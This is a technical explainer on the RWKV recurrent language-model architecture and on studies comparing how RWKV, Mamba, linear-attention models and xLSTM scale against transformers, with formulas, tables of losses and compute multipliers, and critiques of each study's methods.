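*RWKV* (Peng, Alcaide and colleagues, 2023) introduced the architecture, whose name stands for receptance, weight, key and value, the four quantities in its central formula. Its first official version is called RWKV-4 because versions 1 to 3 were experimental, according to *A Survey of RWKV* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2024).

Like a transformer, RWKV is a stack of similar layers. It represents each token as a list of d numbers, whose positions are called channels. Every layer has a time-mixing block, which replaces attention and brings in information from earlier tokens, and a channel-mixing block, which combines information across channels.

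The time-mixing block handles each token in four steps:

1. Blend the token's input with the previous token's input, in proportions that the network learns for each channel.
2. Multiply the blends by three weight matrices, which gives the receptance r, the key k and the value v.
3. In each channel, compute a weighted average of the values of all the tokens so far.
4. Squash the receptance to between 0 and 1, multiply the average by it, and multiply the result by a fourth matrix.

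In step 3, an earlier token i has the weight e^(k_i) × λ^(t−1−i), where t is the position of the current token. The network learns one decay factor λ, between 0 and 1, for each channel, and it stays fixed after training. After 50 steps, a token keeps about 0.5% of its original weight if λ = 0.9 and about 95% if λ = 0.999. In a 169-million-parameter model, Peng and colleagues found many decay factors near 0 in the first layer, which therefore uses mainly information from neighbouring tokens, and several near 1 in the last layers.

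RWKV does not need to keep the earlier tokens to compute this average. It stores only two running sums per channel, the weighted values s and the weights z:

s_t = λ × s_(t−1) + e^(k_t) × v_t

z_t = λ × z_(t−1) + e^(k_t)

The average for token t is then

(s_(t−1) + e^(u+k_t) × v_t) / (z_(t−1) + e^(u+k_t))

where u is a learned bonus for the current token. Suppose that λ is 0.5, all keys and u are 0, and the first three values in a channel are 4, 0 and 2. After two tokens, s is 0.5 × 4 + 0 = 2 and z is 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. The average at the third token is (2 + 2)/(1.5 + 1) = 1.6, the same as from weighting all three values directly.

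Attention weights depend on the current token's query as well as the keys of earlier tokens, whereas in RWKV-4 the relative weights of earlier tokens depend only on their keys and their distance from the current token. The current token's receptance can scale whole channels, but it cannot change the weight of one earlier token relative to another.

The channel-mixing block also blends neighbouring inputs. A matrix expands the blend to 4d numbers, the block sets the negative ones to zero and squares the rest, and another matrix shrinks the result back to d numbers. A second receptance then scales the output. The time-mixing block has four matrices of d² weights each and the channel-mixing block has 9d² weights, so a layer has about 13d². A standard transformer layer has about 12d², so the two are close in size at equal width.

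### Why it trains in parallel

In an LSTM, the matrix multiplications for each token use the layer's output for the previous token, so the hardware has to process a text one token at a time. RWKV's keys, values and receptances depend only on the inputs to the layer, so once the layer below has processed the whole text, the hardware can compute them for all tokens at once, as in a transformer.

Only the running sums have to be updated in order, and this takes very little computation. With 2,048 channels, the matrices in one layer need about 55 million multiplications per token, while the sums need a few operations per channel. The channels do not interact in this step, so the hardware can also process them in parallel. This makes it practical to train RWKV with billions of parameters. When generating text, the network applies the same formulas one token at a time and keeps only its state.

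### From RWKV-4 to RWKV-7

Later versions replaced the running sums with a matrix S for each head, a group of channels that works separately:

| Version | State update | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| RWKV-4 | s_t = λ s_(t−1) + e^(k_t) v_t | two sums per channel, fixed decay |
| RWKV-5 | S_t = S_(t−1) diag(λ) + v_tᵀk_t | a matrix as state |
| RWKV-6 | S_t = S_(t−1) diag(λ_t) + v_tᵀk_t | decay depends on the current text |
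| RWKV-7 | S_t = S_(t−1) (diag(λ_t) − κ_tᵀ(a_t ⊙ κ_t)) + v_tᵀk_t | removes old content selectively |

The product v_tᵀk_t is a matrix that stores the value under its key. The network reads the state S by multiplying it by the receptance, which mostly returns values whose keys are similar to the receptance. Since RWKV-5, the receptance has therefore worked much like a query in attention.

Decay makes room by weakening everything stored in a channel. *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds a step that erases selectively. The vector κ_t, scaled to length 1, identifies the content to remove, and a_t sets how much to remove in each channel. The symbol ⊙ means multiplication channel by channel. The key used for removal can differ from the one used for storage. RWKV-7 also drops the receptance from the channel-mixing block.

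Peng and colleagues found that using a single decay factor per head instead of one per channel raised the validation loss of a six-layer test model from 2.541 to 2.609, the largest of the four effects they measured. They also proved that RWKV-7 can track items through an arbitrarily long series of swaps, which a transformer of fixed depth cannot do if a standard conjecture in complexity theory holds. The proof concerns what the network can represent, not how fast training lowers the loss.

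The state has also grown. RWKV-4 keeps five numbers per channel in each layer, including some housekeeping values, and RWKV-7 keeps 66. A standard transformer stores two numbers per channel in each layer, a key and a value, for every token it has read. The RWKV-4 state therefore takes as much room as the keys and values of 2.5 tokens, and the RWKV-7 state takes as much as those of 33 tokens.

The largest model in either RWKV paper is the 14-billion-parameter RWKV-4 from 2023. Training it on 330 billion tokens took about 2.8 × 10^22 FLOPs. The largest RWKV-7 model in the 2025 paper has 2.9 billion parameters but was trained on 5.6 trillion tokens. By the 6ND rule, that took about 10^23 FLOPs, as much as Delphi's largest run. However, 2.5 trillion of the 5.6 trillion tokens were used to train an RWKV-6 model, which the team then converted to the RWKV-7 design.

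### The 45 models of 2023

Kaplan and colleagues reported that LSTMs do not quite follow the straight line that transformers follow when loss and compute are plotted on logarithmic axes. To test whether RWKV does, Peng and colleagues trained 45 RWKV-4 models, varying the model size and dataset size. They selected the runs on the efficient frontier, where no other run reached a lower loss with the same compute or less, and fitted a straight line to them. The fit had an r² of 0.994, so the line accounted for 99.4% of the variation in the plotted losses. When they extended the line to ten times more compute, r² was 0.875.

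"RWKV: Reinventing RNNs for the Transformer Era" concludes that RWKV follows the same general form of scaling law as transformers. The result supports that claim and shows that the weakness Kaplan and colleagues saw in LSTMs need not apply to every recurrent network.

The fit is weaker evidence of the curve's exact shape. A straight line has no irreducible loss, but over a limited range it can closely match a law that has one. The invented law from the start has an irreducible loss of 1.8, yet a straight line fitted to it over a hundredfold range of compute also has an r² of about 0.99. The r² of 0.875 outside the fitted range is hard to interpret because losses vary less over one order of magnitude than over several, so the same error in nats gives a lower r². Peng and colleagues gave no error in nats, so their forecast error cannot be converted into compute and compared with Delphi's.

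Their compute figures are also slightly inconsistent. The formula in the text counts both vocabulary matrices, the input embedding and the output layer, but the listed operation counts include only one. The formula gives 30% more compute than the list for the 169-million-parameter model and 2% more for the 14-billion-parameter one. If the plot used the formula, the curve would look slightly too steep.

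Peng and colleagues trained no transformers for their scaling experiment, which is the bigger gap in the evidence. Their fit therefore cannot show that RWKV has the same exponent as a transformer or is equally efficient. They did compare their finished models with three families of transformers, Pythia, OPT and BLOOM, and found similar benchmark scores at similar compute. But other teams trained those transformers with different recipes, and only Pythia was trained on the same collection of text as RWKV.

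### RWKV and a transformer trained alike

*Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (Saunders, Ren and He, 2026) provides a fairer comparison. It mainly studies a spiking version of RWKV, with ordinary RWKV and a transformer as baselines. In the spiking version, artificial neurons output only 0 or 1, which could save energy on specialised chips. All three architectures were trained with the same educational web text, batch size and learning-rate schedule, but the learning rate was tuned separately for each. Saunders, Ren and He ran IsoFLOP experiments at four budgets from 3 × 10^17 to 10^19 FLOPs.

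Several of the study's main results apply only to the spiking model. Its optimal size grew with compute C as C^0.75 when Saunders and colleagues left both vocabulary matrices out of the parameter count, C^0.62 when they included the output layer, and C^0.56 when they included both. These matrices held between 15% and 67% of the parameters, so counting them changed the exponent, as Pearce and Song had found in transformers. Saunders and colleagues also predicted that the spiking model's loss at 10^20 FLOPs, ten times their largest budget, would be 2.74 nats. They measured 2.76, and the error was equivalent to roughly 16% of the compute.

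None of this gives an exponent for ordinary RWKV, for which they published only the lowest loss at each budget. Those losses do allow a direct comparison with the transformer:

| Compute, FLOPs | Transformer loss | Ordinary RWKV loss | Gap | Compute multiplier for RWKV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^17 | 3.195 | 3.363 | 0.168 | – |
| 10^18 | 3.012 | 3.177 | 0.165 | 3.0 |
| 3 × 10^18 | 2.878 | 3.030 | 0.152 | 3.4 |
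| 10^19 | 2.671 | 2.835 | 0.164 | 2.6 |

The multipliers in the last column are interpolated. At 10^19 FLOPs, RWKV reached a loss of 2.835. The transformer's loss fell from 2.878 at 3 × 10^18 FLOPs to 2.671 at 10^19, so it passed 2.835 about 21% of the way between those budgets on a logarithmic scale, at 3.9 × 10^18 FLOPs. RWKV therefore needed 2.6 times as much compute to reach the same loss. The smallest budget has no multiplier because the transformer would have matched RWKV's loss of 3.363 with less compute than any of its runs used.

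So at this scale, ordinary RWKV needs about three times as much compute as a transformer. That is a substantial disadvantage for a developer who wants the lowest loss on short texts.

### A gap that does not shrink

Saunders and colleagues describe the gap between RWKV and the transformer as a constant cost of about 0.16 nats. A constant gap sounds like a mild result, but it is worse for RWKV than a constant multiplier. If the two architectures share E and γ and differ only in the coefficient K, then

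gap = (E + K_RWKV/C^γ) − (E + K_transformer/C^γ) = (K_RWKV − K_transformer)/C^γ

The gap should then shrink at the same rate as the reducible loss. Compute grew 33-fold over the experiment, so the gap should have fallen from 0.168 nats to 0.09 with γ = 0.18 (from the refitted Chinchilla constants) or to 0.11 with γ = 0.115 (from the Olmo fit). The actual gap fell only to 0.164 nats.

Taken at face value, this suggests that RWKV's scaling law differs from the transformer's in more than the coefficient. RWKV could have a lower exponent, so that its reducible loss falls more slowly. Or its loss could level off at a higher floor. That would conflict with the idea that irreducible loss is a property of the text, but it is conceivable if RWKV's state always loses some useful information.

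These explanations lead to very different forecasts. To see how different, assume that E is 1.8 for the transformer and fit each version to the four pairs of losses. When both architectures share this E but have their own exponents, γ comes out at about 0.13 for the transformer and 0.12 for RWKV. Extrapolating to Delphi's 10^23 FLOPs gives:

| Explanation | Gap at 10^23 FLOPs | Compute multiplier for RWKV |
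|---|---|---|
| Same exponent, higher coefficient | 0.04 nats | 3 |
| Lower exponent for RWKV | 0.10 nats | 10 |
| Higher floor for RWKV | 0.16 nats | 37 |

An extrapolation over a factor of 10,000 from four budgets is only an illustration, but it shows that a developer could not ignore the question.

Four budgets are too few to distinguish these explanations, because the differences between them are about as small as the irregularities in the data. The best fit with a shared exponent puts the gap at 0.20 nats for the smallest budget and 0.13 for the largest, within 0.04 of the measured values. But the transformer's fitted curve has a similar error even with its own exponent, and is 0.03 nats too low at 3 × 10^18 FLOPs. Both architectures also improved faster between the top two budgets than between the middle two, whereas a power law with a floor should flatten. Each law has three constants,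 so four points leave very little data to check the fit.

The spiking results point to errors of the same size. At 10^18 FLOPs, the spiking model's lowest loss is 3.482 in the table that compares the three architectures but 3.441 in another table. At 3 × 10^18 FLOPs, the two figures are 3.296 and 3.256. The full grid of runs supports the lower figures. Saunders and colleagues published no such grid for the baselines, so readers cannot check whether those losses are also too high. If the baseline losses at the two middle budgets were also 0.04 nats too high, the multipliers would be 2.4, 3.3 and 3.3, and RWKV would no longer seem to catch up at the largest budget.

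These small runs also don't determine the irreducible loss, E. A Chinchilla-style fit to the spiking runs put E at about 2.7 nats, but the transformer had reached 2.671 on the same text. Saunders and colleagues warn that 19 runs are too few to determine five constants. The estimated exponent for optimal model size also changed as compute budgets were added, from 0.45 with two to 0.54 with three and 0.56 with four.

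### Limits of the 2026 comparison

Each update used only 16 passages of 1,024 tokens, or about 16,000 tokens. Porian and colleagues found that small batches help small transformers, but larger runs usually benefit from larger batches. The fixed batch size may therefore have hurt the runs with the largest budgets, and it may have affected the two architectures differently. Tuning the learning rate separately for each architecture was sensible, but it doesn't rule out these effects.

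Short passages keep the transformer's attention compute low, but they may also help RWKV. In each layer, attention adds roughly T/(12d) times the compute of the other matrix products, where T is the length of the text and d is the model's width. For 1,024 tokens and a width of 768, that is 11%. If the transformer's compute budgets leave out attention, as the 6ND rule does, a multiplier of 3.0 should be about 2.7. With 16,384 tokens, attention would raise the layer's compute to 2.8 times that of the other matrix products, which would nearly cancel RWKV's disadvantage if the losses stayed the same. They might not, because RWKV's small state would have to store more information. At the same text length, attention would also add proportionally less compute in a wider transformer.

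Each baseline configuration used only one random seed. Repeated runs of the spiking model differed by at most 0.003 nats, so seeds are probably not the main source of error.

The version of RWKV matters most for anyone choosing an architecture today. Saunders and colleagues built on the 2023 design, and their count of 13d² weights per layer matches RWKV-4. They therefore compared their transformer with a recurrent network that lacked a matrix state, input-dependent decay and selective removal, so the threefold multiplier should not be applied to RWKV-7.

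### What is known about RWKV-7

Peng and colleagues trained RWKV-7 at three sizes on the Pile, the same collection of text as RWKV-4 and Pythia. In the table, perplexity is e raised to the loss, so lower is better, and LAMBADA is the test of predicting a passage's last word:

| Approximate size | Measure | Pythia | RWKV-4 | RWKV-7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 billion | Average benchmark score | 45.5 | 46.7 | 49.8 |
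| 0.4 billion | Average benchmark score | 51.4 | 51.6 | 56.0 |
| 1.4 billion | Average benchmark score | 57.9 | 57.2 | 62.6 |
| 0.16 billion | LAMBADA perplexity | 37.3 | 29.2 | 14.2 |
| 0.4 billion | LAMBADA perplexity | 10.8 | 13.1 | 7.2 |
| 1.4 billion | LAMBADA perplexity | 6.1 | 7.1 | 4.8 |

RWKV-4 is ahead of Pythia at the smallest size and behind it at the largest on both measures, which would fit a lower scaling exponent for RWKV-4. RWKV-7 stays well ahead as the models grow. Its lead in average score increases slightly, from 4.3 to 4.7 points, but its lead in perplexity shrinks, with Pythia's falling from 2.6 to 1.3 times RWKV-7's. Pythia also uses an old transformer recipe and was trained on about 10% less text, so a lead over it doesn't show that RWKV-7 beats a modern transformer.

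*Don't Pay Attention* (2025), which introduces a rival architecture called Avey, does include a stronger transformer. It compares perplexity for models of about 150 million, 500 million and 1.5 billion parameters, trained on 2, 7 and 20 billion tokens. RWKV-7 did well at the smallest size but gained the least from extra compute of the four architectures.

This looks like evidence for a lower exponent, but the training settings undermine it. RWKV-7 had the transformer's learning rates in these runs, three to five times higher than the rates that the same paper lists as the best known for RWKV-7. In longer runs on 100 billion tokens, with those lower rates, it had higher average benchmark scores than the transformer at all three sizes:

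| Approximate size | Transformer | RWKV-7 |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 41.7 | 42.5 |
| 500 million | 46.7 | 48.0 |
| 1.5 billion | 52.5 | 53.2 |

The lead does not steadily grow or shrink with model size. Badly chosen learning rates are therefore a plausible cause of the flat curve, though the two experiments also differ in the amount of training text and in what they measure.

The RWKV-7 paper also lists final training losses for four larger runs, from 2.53 for the smallest model to 1.87 for the largest. These losses cannot be used to fit a scaling law because the smaller models were trained on less text, and all four started from older RWKV models with different training histories.

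## How linear attention, Mamba and xLSTM scale

No controlled study compares how RWKV-7 and a modern transformer scale, but such studies exist for several related architectures. Three studies compare linear-time models with transformers trained at several sizes. The largest, on xLSTM, includes runs that used nearly as much training compute as the largest RWKV-7 model.

### Three ways to update a state

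Linear attention leaves out the softmax of ordinary attention. The weight of each earlier value is then just the product of its key and the current query. The query can therefore wait until the end, and the network can add up everything else in one matrix as it reads:

S_t = S_(t−1) + v_tᵀk_t

This is the RWKV-5 update without the decay. The network reads the matrix the same way, with the query in place of the receptance. Nothing leaves the matrix, so values with similar keys blend together as the text gets longer, and many variants add a decay for this reason.

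In Mamba, the network uses the current token to compute how much of the old state to keep and how much of the new input to write. In the simplest case, the update for one channel is

h_t = (1 − g_t) × h_(t−1) + g_t × x_t

where g_t lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the network skips the token, and at 1 it replaces the old state completely. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, call this selection. They tested it by asking small networks to copy certain tokens scattered at random among meaningless ones. Making the update depend on the input raised the accuracy of one simple network from 18.3% to 97.0%.

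The main layer of xLSTM has a matrix like that of linear attention, with two gates:

S_t = f_t × S_(t−1) + i_t × v_tᵀk_t

The forget gate f_t sets how much of the old matrix to keep, and the input gate i_t sets how strongly to write the new value. The network computes the two gates separately, so it can write a lot without erasing a lot, which the simple Mamba update above cannot do. The matrices are large. In one 7-billion-parameter xLSTM, each layer's state takes as much memory as a transformer's keys and values for 128 tokens, compared with 33 tokens for RWKV-7.

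### Mamba and the choice of baseline

Gu and Dao trained models of about 125 million, 350 million, 760 million and 1.3 billion parameters on the Pile, with roughly 20 tokens per parameter. By the 6ND rule, training took from about 2 × 10^18 FLOPs for the smallest models to 2 × 10^20 for the largest. They compared Mamba with two transformers. One followed GPT-3's 2020 design and training recipe. The other, Transformer++, added improvements that PaLM and LLaMA later popularized, including a better way of encoding word positions, a gated feed-forward block and a peak learning rate five times as high.

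Mamba scaled better than the older GPT-3 design but only about as well as the newer Transformer++, and it came closest to Transformer++ on longer texts. A comparison with the GPT-3 design alone would have made a linear-time model appear to scale better than transformers.

Much of the difference between the baselines probably comes from training. Gu and Dao also trained Hyena, another attention-free model, with both training recipes, and the newer recipe alone lowered Hyena's loss considerably. Mamba used the newer recipe, so its lead over the GPT-3 design comes from both a better architecture and better training.

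The paper's best-known claim, that Mamba matches transformers twice its size, has the same problem. After training on 300 billion tokens, the 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba had a perplexity of 6.22 on the Pile, compared with 6.73 for Pythia at the same size and 6.51 for Pythia with 6.9 billion parameters. But Pythia uses an old recipe, and this longer test did not include Transformer++.

A fair comparison needs a well-tuned training recipe for each architecture. Chen and colleagues fit a separate recipe for each design they compare, because settings that scale badly make its compute-optimal law look worse. Gu and Dao mostly applied one rule, five times GPT-3's learning rate, to all the models trained with the newer recipe. They also kept the ratio of tokens to parameters nearly constant, so their runs cannot separate the loss due to limited model size from the loss due to limited training data.

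### Three linear-time designs up to 7 billion parameters

Shen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models*, extended the range to 7 billion parameters. They trained a LLaMA-style transformer and three linear-time models at six sizes, starting at 70 million parameters, on up to 300 billion tokens of English and Chinese text. The linear-time models were TNL, which is linear attention with a fixed decay; HGRN2, whose decay depends on the text; and cosFormer2, which has no decay.

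They fitted a power law without an irreducible loss to the lowest loss at each compute budget. The last two columns below follow from their constants and give the compute the transformer needs to match each linear-time model. C = 1 appears to correspond to roughly 10^20 FLOPs, judging by the model sizes and token counts that the fits give:

| Architecture | Fitted loss | Exponent for optimal size | Transformer's multiplier at C = 1 | Transformer's multiplier at C = 100 |
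|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 3.709/C^0.0798 | 0.712 | – | – |
| TNL | 3.539/C^0.0768 | 0.647 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| HGRN2 | 3.479/C^0.0753 | 0.643 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| cosFormer2 | 3.588/C^0.0756 | 0.652 | 1.5 | 1.2 |

All three linear-time models do better than the transformer, LLaMA, at low compute, but LLaMA improves fastest as compute grows. The points where the fitted curves cross are almost meaningless, because they depend on tiny differences between exponents. The fits imply that LLaMA would overtake cosFormer2 at around 3 × 10^23 FLOPs, HGRN2 at 10^26 and TNL at 6 × 10^26, which is about the compute of Grok 4. The exponents for LLaMA and TNL differ by 0.003. A difference of 0.004 would put their crossing at about one fiftieth of the compute, and a difference of 0.002 would put it at more than 2,000 times as much.

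The difference may come from how Shen and colleagues counted compute. Their formula assumes that attention compares each token with the whole text, but a language model compares it only with earlier tokens, which is half as many on average. Halving the attention term reduces compute by about 36% for the smallest transformer and 12% for the largest. Over a thousandfold range of compute, this would lower the transformer's exponent from 0.080 to about 0.076, the same as for the linear-time models. The study is therefore compatible with equal exponents and a moderate advantage in the coefficient.

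There are other reasons to treat the fits as rough. For the linear-time models, compute is almost exactly proportional to N × D, so the exponents for optimal size and optimal data should add up to 1, but their sums range from 1.09 to 1.12. Every model also had the same learning rate of 0.0003, a tenth of the rate Gu and Dao used for their smallest Mamba. If that was too low for the small models, all four curves are too steep.

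The comparison also depended on the shape of the baseline transformer. At 1 billion parameters, a transformer with 32 layers had a perplexity of 26.2 on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles. A wider one with 24 layers reached 19.8, better than any linear-time model of that size and training length, but it still did worse than TNL and HGRN2 on LAMBADA. At 7 billion parameters, the linear-time models scored 21 to 31 on a test of finding a fact in a long text, while the transformer scored 60.

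### The xLSTM study

Beck and colleagues presented a much larger comparison at ICLR 2026. They trained 672 models (292 transformers and 380 xLSTMs) with 80 million to 7 billion parameters. Each run used 2 billion to 2 trillion tokens and 2.8 × 10^18 to 8.5 × 10^22 FLOPs. All the runs together used 3.2 × 10^23 FLOPs, about three times the compute of Delphi's largest run.

Beck and colleagues trained all the models on the same filtered web text, normally in sequences of 8,192 tokens. In one set of runs, they used fixed token-to-parameter ratios from 22 to 2,200. In the other, they built IsoFLOP profiles at five compute budgets from 6 × 10^18 to 6 × 10^20 FLOPs. They matched the learning-rate decay to the length of each run and tuned the learning rate for selected model sizes.

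At every budget, the best xLSTM had a lower loss than the best transformer. In the IsoFLOP fits, compute-optimal xLSTMs are also larger. At 6 × 10^20 FLOPs, the best transformer has 2.0 billion parameters and the best xLSTM has 2.8 billion, and both train on a little under 40 billion tokens. At 6 × 10^18 FLOPs, the best transformer has about 140 million parameters and the best xLSTM about 230 million.

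When Beck and colleagues plotted the loss of these compute-optimal models against their size, the points for both architectures fell close to one line. A compute-optimal transformer and a compute-optimal xLSTM of the same size therefore have about the same loss, but the xLSTM needs less compute to get there. If that line holds exactly, the published fits give a compute multiplier for the transformer:

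| Size of both models | Transformer, FLOPs | xLSTM, FLOPs | Transformer's multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 3.2 × 10^18 | 1.3 × 10^18 | 2.4 |
| 400 million | 3.6 × 10^19 | 1.7 × 10^19 | 2.1 |
| 1 billion | 1.8 × 10^20 | 9.0 × 10^19 | 2.0 |
| 4 billion | 2.0 × 10^21 | 1.1 × 10^21 | 1.8 |
| 67 billion | 2.7 × 10^23 | 2.0 × 10^23 | 1.4 |

The last two rows are beyond the IsoFLOP budgets. The advantage is substantial in the measured range, but it shrinks as the models grow, so this study is not enough reason to expect a factor of two at frontier scale.

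### Exponents under over-training

Beck and colleagues also checked whether xLSTM keeps improving when it trains on far more tokens than is compute-optimal. For each token-to-parameter ratio, they fitted a power law in compute without an irreducible loss and obtained these exponents:

| Tokens per parameter | 22 | 44 | 110 | 220 | 550 | 1,100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xLSTM | 0.047 | 0.046 | 0.046 | 0.047 | 0.047 | 0.047 |
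| Transformer | 0.050 | 0.048 | 0.047 | 0.048 | 0.049 | – |

The xLSTM exponent hardly changes over a fiftyfold range of token-to-parameter ratios, so over-training raises its loss curve without flattening it. These fits leave out the irreducible loss E, which makes their exponents much lower than the γ of 0.115 to 0.18 from earlier fits, so the two should not be compared.

The transformer's exponent is higher than xLSTM's at all five ratios where both appear, but only by 0.001 to 0.003. A difference of 0.002 would cut xLSTM's compute advantage by about a quarter for every thousandfold increase in compute. The multipliers from the IsoFLOP fits fall at nearly the same rate, from 2.4 to 1.8 over a 600-fold increase. Two separate sets of runs thus suggest that xLSTM's lead slowly narrows, at least for texts of 8,192 tokens.

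The estimate of how fast the optimal xLSTM size grows with compute is less certain. The IsoFLOP profiles give an exponent of 0.547, but the constants from the direct fit to the whole loss surface imply only 0.48. With 1,000 times more compute, the optimal model would be 44 times larger by the first estimate and 27 times larger by the second. The IsoFLOP estimate is probably better, because the 35 runs used in the direct fit all had at least 22 tokens per parameter, so few were near or below the optimal ratio. But even the IsoFLOP estimate may be too high. The transformers in the same experiment had an exponent of 0.575, close to the 0.571 that Porian and colleagues found before they tuned all the settings for each model size. After that tuning, their exponent fell to about 0.5.

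### What attention adds to the bill

The 6ND rule would hide part of xLSTM's advantage because it leaves out attention. Kaplan and colleagues gave a fuller formula for processing one token:

compute per token ≈ 2N + 2 × layers × context × width

The second term is for attention, where each layer computes a score and adds a weighted value for every earlier token. Each step takes about two operations per channel. On average, half the context comes before a given token, so attention takes 2 × 2 × context/2 × width operations per layer for each token. Training triples both terms.

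For a transformer with 7 billion parameters, 32 layers and a width of 4,096, the formula gives:

| Text length, tokens | 2N, billion operations | Attention, billion operations | Total, relative to 2N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 14.0 | 2.1 | 1.15 |
| 131,072 | 14.0 | 34.4 | 3.45 |

Updating the state of an xLSTM this size takes about 0.15 billion operations per token at context lengths of both 8,192 and 131,072 tokens, according to the operation counts of Beck and colleagues. The 6ND rule therefore leaves out 13% of the transformer's compute at 8,192 tokens and only about 1% of the xLSTM's. At 131,072 tokens, it leaves out 71% of the transformer's compute.

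The attention term is small only in models much wider than one twelfth of the text length, as those of Kaplan and colleagues were. At a text length of 8,192, one twelfth is 683, which is not far below the width of a small model. At 131,072 it is 10,923, well above the width of the 7-billion-parameter model. Beck and colleagues warned in their conference presentation that the usual count is not good enough for comparing model classes or text lengths.

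Attention's share of compute also explains why the lead narrows. At a fixed text length, that share is smaller in wider transformers. At 8,192 tokens, attention adds about 40% to the transformer's compute at 1 billion parameters and 15% at 7 billion.

But attention explains only part of xLSTM's lead. The compute-optimal transformer with 1 billion parameters trains on 22.8 billion tokens and the xLSTM on 16.4 billion. The transformer needs about 1.4 times as many tokens and 1.4 times as much compute per token, which together make up the factor of two. The difference in tokens is less certain than the difference in compute per token. According to the refitted Chinchilla constants, training such a model on 1.4 times as much text lowers its loss by about 0.04 nats, so the difference in tokens would disappear if the xLSTMs lay only slightly above the shared line.

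Text length may also explain part of the contrast with the RWKV-4 comparison by Saunders and colleagues. In that comparison, which used passages of 1,024 tokens, the recurrent model needed about three times as much compute as a transformer. In a transformer of width 768, going from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens multiplies the compute of each layer by 1.7. That increase is too small to turn a threefold disadvantage into a twofold advantage, so the newer design of xLSTM and differences in training must account for the rest.

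### Text length and the best model size

Attention also changes the best way to spend a budget. Beck and colleagues repeated the IsoFLOP experiment with texts of 2,048 and 16,384 tokens. At 10^20 FLOPs, their fits give these compute-optimal models:

| Text length, tokens | Transformer | xLSTM |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 0.81 billion parameters, 21 billion tokens | 1.08 billion parameters, 16 billion tokens |
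| 8,192 | 0.72 billion parameters, 18 billion tokens | 1.06 billion parameters, 18 billion tokens |
| 16,384 | 0.61 billion parameters, 15 billion tokens | 1.04 billion parameters, 17 billion tokens |

With a fixed compute budget, attention takes a larger share of the compute as texts get longer, so the best transformer has fewer parameters and trains on fewer tokens. The best xLSTM's parameter and token counts hardly change. A token-to-parameter rule for transformers is therefore valid only near the text length at which it was measured, while a rule for xLSTM should be useful over a wider range.

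Losses at different text lengths cannot be compared, because packing documents into longer sequences changes the mix of training text. Within each length, xLSTM had a lower loss than the transformer, and its lead grew with length. It was already ahead at 2,048 tokens, where attention adds only about 10% to the compute of a 1-billion-parameter transformer. This supports the view that xLSTM's advantage does not come only from counting attention's compute.

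The transformer's attention term could give the xLSTM a large compute advantage on very long texts. If both architectures needed the same number of tokens, a 7-billion-parameter transformer trained entirely on texts of 131,072 tokens would use 3.4 times as much compute as an xLSTM. Developers usually train on shorter texts first and keep the longest ones for a late stage, so the average ratio is much lower. The xLSTM's loss also might not keep up at that length, because its state would have to summarise 131,072 tokens in the space of about 128, and the experiments stop at 16,384 tokens.

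### How far to trust the xLSTM result

Beck, Böck and Hochreiter work at NXAI, a company that develops xLSTM, and they based the training recipe for both architectures on the one for their own xLSTM 7B. The learning rates for the two architectures are similar and look reasonable, but the recipe may still favor xLSTM because developers know how to get the best out of their own design. A modest improvement to the transformer's recipe could remove a good part of xLSTM's lead. The agreement with Porian and colleagues shows that the best transformer size grows with compute at a normal rate, but not that the transformers reached the lowest loss they could have.

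The baseline is also a Llama-2 design from 2023, in which every layer attends to the whole text. In many newer transformers, most layers attend only to a window of recent tokens, which removes much of the compute that counts against attention here. Gu and Dao's two baselines show how much the choice of transformer can change the result. The newer designs would help most on long texts, where xLSTM's lead is largest.

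Another limit is that Beck and colleagues compare FLOPs, while developers pay for time on a chip. Two operations can take very different amounts of time, depending on how well the hardware handles them. Beck and colleagues report no training times, only the speed of trained models on a single chip. With 16,384 tokens of input, xLSTMs produced their first token in 30% to 50% less time than transformers of the same size. After that, the 7-billion-parameter xLSTM generated each token faster than even the 160-million-parameter transformer. The two architectures used the chip about equally well when reading the input, so FLOPs are probably a fair guide to speed on one chip. Large training runs use thousands of chips, and the researchers did not test those.

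The main result also relies only on average loss. *MesaNet* (2025) notes that an average weights every position in the text equally, and instead subtracts the transformer's loss from the other model's at each position. A recurrent model could do better early in the text, fall behind later as Kaplan and colleagues' LSTMs did, and still have a lower average loss. Beck and colleagues leave tests on tasks and long texts to future work.

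The xLSTM paper's tables extrapolate the compute-optimal sizes to 175 billion parameters, at about 2,000 times the largest IsoFLOP budget. No held-out run checks this extrapolation, so the xLSTM law has not been tested in the way that Delphi tested one for a transformer.

### xLSTM, Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet

An independent group could settle some of these doubts by training xLSTM and its rivals and comparing them. The most direct comparison so far is *On Subquadratic Architectures* (Hartl, Zólyomi and colleagues, 2026), which tests xLSTM against Mamba-2 (a successor to Mamba) and Gated DeltaNet, which can selectively remove old content much as RWKV-7 does. This comparison is not independent, because the researchers work at NXAI and at the university in Linz where xLSTM originated, and two of them, Böck and Hochreiter, also worked on the xLSTM scaling study.

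In one comparison, models of 400 million parameters were trained on code, each with three attention layers out of 24. xLSTM did best on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. When each model had 64 attempts per problem, xLSTM led the next-best design by 1.43 percentage points after 20 billion tokens and by 0.90 after 100 billion. On general reasoning tests after the same runs, it led by less than 0.1 points. In models that forecast time series, xLSTM led clearly at 10 million parameters, but Mamba-2 matched it at 80 million. The lead shrank with more data in one experiment and with larger models in the other, though scores at a few sizes are not scaling laws. Some of the xLSTM layers were also of an older type, not used in the scaling study, that processes tokens strictly in order.

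Other groups have compared Mamba-2 with Gated DeltaNet, usually while introducing a design of their own. In *M²RNN* (2026), Gated DeltaNet has the best perplexity of the existing designs on Wikipedia text at 410 million parameters. In mixture-of-experts models with 7 billion parameters, Mamba-2 has the best perplexity, and Gated DeltaNet is worse than both Mamba-2 and the new design. Some of these gaps are tiny. The new design leads Gated DeltaNet by 0.09 at a perplexity of about 14, which is less than 0.01 nats and well within the variation that Kaplan and colleagues attribute to the random seed. A change in rank between two sizes is therefore weak evidence that the designs have different scaling exponents.

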